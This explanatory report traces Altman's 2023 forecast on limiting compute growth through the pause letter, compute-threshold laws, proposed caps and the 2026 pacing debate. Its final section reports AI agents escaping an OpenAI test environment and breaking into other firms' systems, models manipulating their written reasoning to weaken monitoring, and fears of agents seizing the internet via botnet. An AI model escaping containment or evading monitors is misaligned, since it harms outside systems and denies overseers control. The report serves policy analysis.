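# Sam Altman's 2023 forecast that AI developers may need to limit the growth of training compute

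## February to May 2023: what Altman wrote and how the pause letter used it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. On February 24, 2023, a few weeks before the release of a stronger model, GPT-4, he published *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023). The essay explained how OpenAI meant to approach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Most of it concerns the gradual release of products, the sharing of benefits and OpenAI's unusual corporate structure. In one sentence of a paragraph about outside checks, Altman forecast that the leading developers may one day need to agree to slow the growth of the computing power they use to build new models. The sentence became well known a month later, when critics of the AI race quoted it back to the company.

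### The paragraph, clause by clause

In the paragraph on OpenAI's website, Altman wrote that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and he promised more detail later in the year. He then proposed independent review before a developer starts to train a future system, which is a stricter check because it happens before the model exists. In the same sentence, he wrote that "the most advanced efforts" might agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". He also asked for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or withdraw one from use. Finally, he wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

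Altman wrote that audits, public standards and government insight are important, but of review before training and the limit on compute he wrote only that "At some point, it may be important". The sentence gives no date, no event that would show the point had come, and no figure for how fast compute could grow. It does not identify the most advanced efforts or specify whether the limit would apply to each training run or to all the compute a company uses to build models, including failed experiments. The limit would come from an agreement among developers, would let compute keep rising, and would not apply to the compute that serves customers.

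The most likely reason for wanting such a limit appears near the end of the essay, where Altman discussed "takeoff", the passage from the first AGI to far more capable systems. He said an AGI that could speed up its own development might change the world surprisingly quickly. "We think a slower takeoff is easier to make safe," he wrote, and he added that coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures "will likely be important". He thought society might need the time to adapt even if the technical problems did not require a slowdown. His prediction about coordination is firmer than the one about compute. Limiting compute growth is one way to slow down, but the passage does not mention compute, so it is unclear whether Altman had that in mind.

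Another passage, reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, helps to explain why he wrote "at some point" and not "now". Many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is a stock of chips that current methods don't fully use, so a new method could make a sudden leap by using all of them. On this view, developers should move quickly at first and slow down later. One reader in the thread asked why an early AGI would mean a small overhang, when developers could still spend far more on chips than they did. Another later pointed out that Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips, which seemed inconsistent with worrying about an overhang.

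Altman's claim that a limit may be important at some point can hardly turn out false, so a useful test has to be narrower. It would check whether leading developers or governments now recognise the need for a limit, whether the most advanced efforts have reached an agreement, and whether that agreement limits compute or something else. Recognition alone would bear out the forecast as worded, since Altman wrote only that the need might arise. An agreement to limit compute would show that developers had acted on it.

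### What a limit on compute growth would do

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model, or the chips that supply it. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a count of its arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. By one estimate, training GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 28 followed by 24 zeros.

Altman had good reasons to single out compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of AI progress, and includes compute because more of it lets developers train larger models on larger datasets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also describes three ways governments can use compute: to see what developers are doing, to steer resources toward safe and beneficial work, and to enforce prohibitions.

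People often confuse three kinds of rules on compute. A growth-rate limit, which Altman described, lets training compute rise only by a set factor in a given period. A compute cap sets a fixed maximum for any training run. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an October 2023 proposal, relies on a cap to enforce a moratorium on advanced AI outside a single international body. Under a compute threshold, a developer whose run exceeds a set amount of compute may continue but takes on duties, such as reporting the run to a government. Altman's request for government insight into runs "above a certain scale" implies a threshold, and lawmakers later used compute mostly as a threshold.

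Altman put no numbers on his growth-rate limit, but others soon tried. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed on March 30 that the compute used in the largest training runs should grow by no more than 58% a year, or double about every 18 months. It was then roughly tripling each year. The proposed ceiling started at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and would reach 10²⁵ in 2027. GPT-4 was already far above the ceiling, and OpenAI would have had to hold the model back until March 2029. A growth-rate limit can therefore amount to a pause of several years if it starts from a level that the leading developer has already passed. Nardo deliberately set the starting date in the past, because if the limit started on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser one would gain by stalling.

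Nardo's rule would also adjust for algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. If a new technique cut the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the rule would multiply the model's recorded compute by the same factor. This addresses the main weakness of a plain limit on compute, which is that better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

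Some round, purely illustrative rates show how much this matters. Suppose that compute grows 4 times a year. In three years it rises 4 × 4 × 4 = 64-fold. A limit of 2 times a year would hold the rise to 8-fold. Now suppose that algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a 27-fold gain over the three years. The combined gain is 64 × 27 = 1,728-fold without the limit and 8 × 27 = 216-fold with it. So the limit slows progress but does not stop it. It also buys less time than the compute figures suggest. Counting compute alone, developers under the limit would need six years to reach the 64-fold mark instead of three. Counting efficiency as well, they would reach the 1,728-fold mark in about four years and two months, a delay of 14 months. (These products do not measure capability directly. A 216-fold gain means that the old methods would have needed 216 times the compute to produce the same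 model.)

The real rates are of the same order. *Trends in AI*, a tracker that the research group Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

The multiplication assumes that efficiency would go on tripling each year if compute growth slowed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that much of the measured progress in methods depends on scale, so what looks like a steady yearly improvement may partly be a by-product of bigger training runs. If efficiency growth slowed in step with compute growth, the limit would reduce the combined gain much more. Going from 4 times a year to 2 times a year means one doubling of compute instead of two, which halves the growth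 rate. Halving the growth rate of efficiency as well would lower its yearly factor from 3 to about 1.7, and the combined gain over three years to about 42-fold.

| Illustrative case | Compute after 3 years | Efficiency after 3 years | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit: compute grows 4 times a year | 64-fold | 27-fold | 1,728-fold |
| Limit of 2 times a year, efficiency unaffected | 8-fold | 27-fold | 216-fold |
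| Limit of 2 times a year, efficiency slows in step | 8-fold | about 5-fold | about 42-fold |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a result close to the bottom row. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Nobody has tested this by slowing frontier development, so the choice between the two lower rows still depends on modelling. In either case, the leak gets worse over time. Better hardware and software keep lowering the cost of any given capability, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns, and developers outside the agreement can eventually reach it with unmonitored chips.

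### Scott Alexander's criticism

Some early readers objected to the timing of what Altman's essay promised. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared it to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil praises environmentalists, accepts their advice, and promises to follow it once climate change starts to be a real threat. Alexander complained that OpenAI likewise showed no regret for what it had done so far and no plan to stop, and promised to behave impeccably only at some later point that OpenAI itself would choose.

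Alexander acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. Every bit of warming does some harm, but an early chatbot may do none, so an AI company might reasonably go fast now and slow down later. He answered that even harmless chatbots use up time needed for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, around 2043. By early 2023, they expected it in 2031. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted, but any such shift leaves alignment researchers fewer years to work.

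He also used the essay's case for gradual change to criticize OpenAI. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one system and wait until people had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, had helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February, and was preparing to release GPT-4.

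Alexander then tried to work out what OpenAI might be thinking. A careful developer with a two-year lead might do best to save it until the models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. Compute "grows slowly and conspicuously", so it could make sense to use up the easy algorithmic gains early and leave chips as the bottleneck. An early scare might also push governments to act while there was still time. He doubted all of this. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so it had no such lead. The alignment researchers he knew were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also required companies to start behaving responsibly just when the stakes were highest.

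Alexander still welcomed the essay, but he wanted firmer triggers for the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. This would be the equivalent of ExxonMobil binding itself to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming. The sentence about compute needed a firm trigger even more, because it didn't include even an example of one. The charter at least gave the example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

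### The pause letter and the replies to it

Altman had not said when such limits might be needed. On March 22, 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted his sentence and replied: "We agree. That point is now." The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI. The letter had 27,565 signatures by May 5, and the count on the institute's website later reached 31,810.

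The letter accepted Altman's forecast but called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Altman had described a lasting agreement under which compute would keep growing, whereas the letter proposed a temporary halt based on a model's power, for which no agreed measure existed. During the halt, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The letter's proposals for audits and for tracking large pools of compute were fairly close to the rest of Altman's paragraph.

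On March 31, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that most researchers regarded total training compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some amount. Such a pause would be a temporary cap on training compute. Only a handful of developers could carry out runs that large, and other AI research would continue.

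Believers in the overhang argument could object to this design. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases the compute overhang. Chip production continues during the halt, so developers can jump ahead as soon as it ends. A growth-rate limit avoids this jump only if the growth it permits roughly matches growth in the supply of chips. Nardo believed that 58% a year was faster than hardware was improving, but developers can also buy more chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5 times a year. A strict growth-rate limit would therefore also build up an overhang, though more slowly than a moratorium.

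Altman responded to the letter on April 13, speaking by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) quotes him as saying that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it was not and would not be "for some time". He also said that the letter left out the safety issues raised by what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* quotes him agreeing with parts of the letter's thrust and with the call for more caution and rigour, but doubting that the letter was the best way to get them.

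Altman's complaint about nuance was fair, but his own sentence had been no more precise about where a limit should fall, and he did not specify one when he complained. The institute had suggested a measure two weeks earlier. On May 30, Altman signed a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed the same day that this statement hardly contained more nuance.

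OpenAI may have come close to observing the six-month pause. Altman told the US Senate on May 16 that the company had no plan to train GPT-5 within the next six months, and in June he said it was "nowhere close" to starting, as The Decoder (2023) reported. A pause that began with the letter would have ended in late September. The Decoder also noted that a Morgan Stanley analysis in February had claimed that GPT-5 was already in training, so outsiders had to rely on Altman's statements. OpenAI had also not agreed to pause, and may simply not have been ready for its next large training run. It could have changed its plans at any time, and its rivals were under no obligation to wait.

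Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down, as the letter had urged, "made little sense" in 2023 (Amodei, 2026). By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, and OpenAI was also calling for shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. He wrote that the question had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

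If Amodei is right, Altman was right to write "at some point", and the letter came too early. His argument has some merit, since the alarming behaviour he cites from 2026 did not exist to be studied in 2023. But Amodei was running a competing laboratory at the time and had his own reasons to keep going, and the researchers who spoke to Alexander in 2023 said that existing models already gave them more than enough to do. Amodei's argument also covers only one use of a pause. The letter also proposed using the time for auditing and setting up regulators, neither of which had to wait for stronger models.

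### From compute to capability

OpenAI returned to the idea on May 22, 2023, but changed what would be limited from compute, as in February, to capability. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the leading developers needed some degree of coordination, and gave two examples of how to get it. Major governments could set up a joint project that included many current efforts, or developers could agree to hold "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to "a certain rate per year".

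The plan still used compute, as a way to monitor developers. The three authors expected the world to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. It would inspect and audit any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could restrict how developers deployed their systems. The authors wrote that tracking compute and energy use gave "some hope" that such a body could work. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it might impose. The authors did not want to stop superintelligence altogether, and thought that doing so would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

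The new wording covers gains from algorithmic efficiency, which a limit on compute misses. If capability follows the combined gain from compute and efficiency, then at the illustrative rates used earlier, a rule that held this gain to 6-fold a year would let compute double while efficiency tripled. If better methods alone delivered the 6-fold gain, compute could not grow at all. But capability is much harder to measure than compute. A developer can work out the FLOP of a training run before it starts, but has to build and test a model to find out what it can do, and by then the developer may already have broken the limit. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not say how to measure capability, or what the yearly rate should be.

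## 2023 to 2026: laws that used compute to trigger duties, not to limit growth

### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, six days before *Governance of superintelligence* came out, Altman told the US Senate that he would rather regulate capability than compute. He said that the most powerful AI systems should need a government licence, and proposed a new federal agency to license and audit them (Fortune, 2025). When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems such a law should cover, Altman replied that the "easiest" way would be to set a threshold of compute, which would have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs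 and the ability to help create new biological agents.

A licensing agency could in principle have slowed the growth of compute by refusing or delaying licences for the largest training runs. Altman did not suggest using it that way, and two years later he had come to oppose prior approval altogether.

At a hearing on May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval" process would affect America's chances in the AI race. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Cristiano Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and thought the industry should work out its own standards before a government body adopted them. The day before, he had visited Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI was building what he called the largest AI training facility in the world, and he said the country needed "a lot more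 of that".

Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of policy going too far. But in February 2023 he had suggested independent review before training, and in May 2023 he had suggested a licence, and either could make a developer wait for an outsider's judgement. By 2025 he was treating that kind of wait as a threat to American leadership. As an example of what had gone wrong in Europe, he said OpenAI often had to launch new features there late.

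### What the laws require

Lawmakers adopted the option Altman had called the easiest, a compute threshold, but did not require a licence. The main rules all use such a threshold to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Report training runs, including planned ones, and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
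| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; the EU can enforce these duties since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Adopt a safety plan and a means of shutdown before training; yearly outside audits from 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
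| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of the five requires independent review before training, which Altman had raised in the same sentence as the limit on compute. SB 1047 came closest. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before they began training, and outside auditors would later have checked each year whether they were following the plan. But the developers would have written the plan themselves, and nobody else would have had to approve it before training started. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who considered the bill's requirements light, writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that most AI companies still opposed it in public or in private. Governor Gavin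 Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The 2023 executive order would at least have given officials notice of a very large training run before it began. It also covered data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that these numbers were provisional and that the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The following month, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, which was, by Epoch AI's count, the first model known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

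The European threshold is ten times lower. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also place a model in that category because of its capabilities. Caputo expects the number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff regulators have. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably passed the threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to this. Altman had told Ossoff in 2023 that any such threshold would have to change.

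The US executive order of June 2026 covers voluntary evaluation of AI models and early access to them. Because participation is voluntary, the order cannot stop a developer from training a larger model.

The binding rules don't limit the growth of training compute either. In California, a company that trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP has the same duties as one that uses 2 × 10²⁶, and a company may go from the smaller amount to the larger in a single year. The laws do give governments some of the insight into large training runs that Altman asked for in February 2023.

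The US government did try to restrict the growth of compute abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that, according to Caputo, divided the world into three tiers and set quotas on the advanced chips most countries could import. An import quota resembles a growth-rate limit because it limits how fast a country can add compute. But the rule did not apply to developers inside the United States, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

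### Proposals for a ceiling

Some of Altman's critics wanted a fixed maximum on compute. In March 2025, Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running an AI system. Governments would write these hard limits into law, and chipmakers would build them into their hardware. The United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They would then need an agreement with other countries to assure each other that nobody was cheating.

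The training cap is meant to keep any one model from becoming too powerful, and the cap on running a model is meant to keep the system from working too fast. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the running cap would allow a single system about 100,000 of them. That cap equals the reporting threshold for data centres in the 2023 executive order. Developers were already close to the training cap when Aguirre proposed it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little under half the cap. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing fivefold each year, developers would reach the cap about six months after Grok-3's release.

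The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, published a much stricter draft of an international agreement in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, used more than 20 times the permitted maximum. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Owners of more than about 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

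A binding limit involves measures such as inspections and control over chips, as both plans show. Both depend on cooperation between the United States and China, and no government has adopted either.

### How fast compute grew

With no limit in place, compute kept growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips.

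OpenAI has expanded faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's data centre capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips also do more work per watt, its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Anthropic started from a lower base and is catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling.

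These totals include the compute that serves customers, which Altman's proposed limit would not have covered. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research, including training. Even the research half has been growing much faster than the 58% a year that Nardo proposed for the largest training runs.

Individual training runs grew less steadily. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) adds that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times as much training compute as GPT-4. That is growth of at most about 55% a year, slightly below Nardo's limit, although the limit would have started from a much lower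 level and also counted gains in efficiency. The largest runs kept growing faster, but they did not always produce the best models.

Epoch AI does not list policy among the causes of this slowdown. OpenAI had found that it could get more from improving the later stages of training than from a bigger model. Applying the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare, and it faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips, since a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips.

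The timing makes it unlikely that developers stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid the duties that came with it. The federal order had been revoked before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and SB 53 took effect after the release of GPT-5. GPT-4 had already passed the European threshold in 2023, so OpenAI would have gained little in Europe from a smaller successor. xAI used far more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3.

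The slowdown may have been temporary. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The largest run it has identified is still Grok 4, from July 2025, which it puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But developers rarely publish such figures, and larger runs may well have followed.

### Why training compute became a weaker guide to capability

Progress did not slow down along with training runs. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. If governments had limited the size of training runs in 2023, many of the models behind this faster progress might have been within the limit.

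Reasoning models get their advantage from a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning. A model is first pretrained to predict a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward it for correct answers or completed tasks, and it learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, the same $2 million of further training could bring a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain to the same performance.

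A saving of that size undermines a legal threshold, because a model that would once have needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold in California and New York, could now need about 2 × 10²⁵ and fall well below it. Lawmakers can partly address this by counting compute from every stage of training, as California's SB 53 does. Caputo doubted that the European cutoff would capture what makes reasoning models capable unless regulators stretched the Act's wording on cumulative training compute quite far.

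Longer reasoning at the time of use is harder to count because it is not part of training. A reasoning model can often give a better answer if it spends more compute on a question, so its capability depends partly on how long its user lets it run. It may also be unclear what counts as training. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model used to write practice material for it. Outsiders also have trouble estimating undisclosed training compute. Epoch AI used to do this from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

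The focus on single training runs also leaves out most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Much of the rest went into experiments, including those that led to better methods. OpenAI's total research compute probably rose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute. Its spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The smaller final run therefore does not show that compute had stopped mattering. A limit on final runs would probably have encouraged the search for better methods, but a limit on all research compute might have slowed it.

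The link between training compute and capability may also partly recover. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for the later stages of training tenfold every four months. They cannot sustain that rate for long, because those stages soon take up a large share of the whole budget. To get further gains from the same methods, developers then have to make the whole run bigger again.

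### The case for still measuring compute

Supporters of compute rules reply that every other measure is worse. Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. But regulators can count compute with little ambiguity once they agree on a method, and developers need scarce equipment to get it. ASML alone makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. A large data centre takes about two years to build and needs as much electricity as a city, whereas software can cross a border in seconds.

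Chips can also help enforce a limit. Aguirre describes one design in which a chip performs a set amount of training and then stops until a regulator renews its permission. In another, trusted stations measure how quickly a chip answers a signed message. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. He says phones already contain similar security features, and argues that current AI chips have the hardware for a first version. Governments would still have to persuade a handful of companies to switch these features on, and to convince their rivals that nobody had tampered with them.

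Outsiders can already track much of the world's AI compute without legal powers to demand information. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the group's survey covers 44% of it, at 86 sites. Smaller shipments of chips are easier to hide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade data from 2024 and 2025 are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. A building's size also does not reveal whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

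How much these weaknesses matter depends on what a rule is for. If a threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to write some reports, which is a small burden for a company that can fund such a run. Compute is a good enough measure for that purpose if regulators keep the threshold up to date. A binding limit needs a better measure, because a developer who evades it gains an advantage over everyone who complies. Such a limit would work better if it covered all of a company's research compute, and Aguirre has a good reason to cap the compute used to run models as well.

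Neither change would account for better algorithms. Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. He admits that a fixed cap would not stay useful for very long if the same were true of the most capable AI systems. At that rate, after three years, developers who stayed within his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could match results that would have needed nearly 16 times as much compute when the cap was set.

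## 2026: AI companies call for a slower pace and delay some of their own training

### June and July: a request for the means to slow down

Calls for a coordinated slowdown returned in June 2026 because AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

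Four days later, OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow frontier development "when needed", so that safety work and society could keep up. Altman had described a similar body in May 2023. But the new plan also made an automated AI researcher, the technology most likely to require such a slowdown, one of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They defended building an automated researcher by arguing that alignment is itself a hard research problem, and that their researchers would need AI's help to make enough progress on it.

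In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped one of its test environments and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement whose only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing, which became the usual word in this debate, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. They wanted an outside party that could hold every company to the same rules and verify compliance.

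By the next day 1,224 people had signed the letter, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. People with quite different views could accept the cautious wording, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found it too cautious. The signatories wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Soares thought security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement began in earnest.

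OpenAI endorsed the statement in words that recall Altman's from 2023. The company said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. This version includes a trigger, the acceleration of AI development, but OpenAI did not say how much acceleration would be too much or mention compute.

The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reported that Altman did not sign, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In a podcast interview after the break-ins, he said developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". He had made much the same argument in February 2023.

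The US government was already restricting who could use some finished models, though not how fast companies could train new ones. That summer, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Nolan notes that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency.

### September: two essays and a White House accord

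Pachocki (2026) went further than Altman had, writing in *An Alien Mind* on September 6 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing any of it out. He hoped that developers would slow down voluntarily until there were shared "safety bars", standards a company must meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce them.

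Pachocki also wrote in the essay that computing power drives progress in AI, and that advances in algorithms tend to go along with access to it. This supports the view that a limit on compute would slow gains in efficiency too, but he did not propose one. He wanted confidence in safety to determine how far developers scale. He also saw a strong reason to keep training smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

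In an essay the same month, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now, although he had thought it made little sense in 2023. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the July incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

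Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

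Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once and had begun working with them by November. Amodei also wanted the leading developers to agree to limit their rate of progress, as Altman and his co-founders had suggested in May 2023. This agreement would be very close to Altman's 2023 forecast, except that the forecast was about limiting the growth of training compute.

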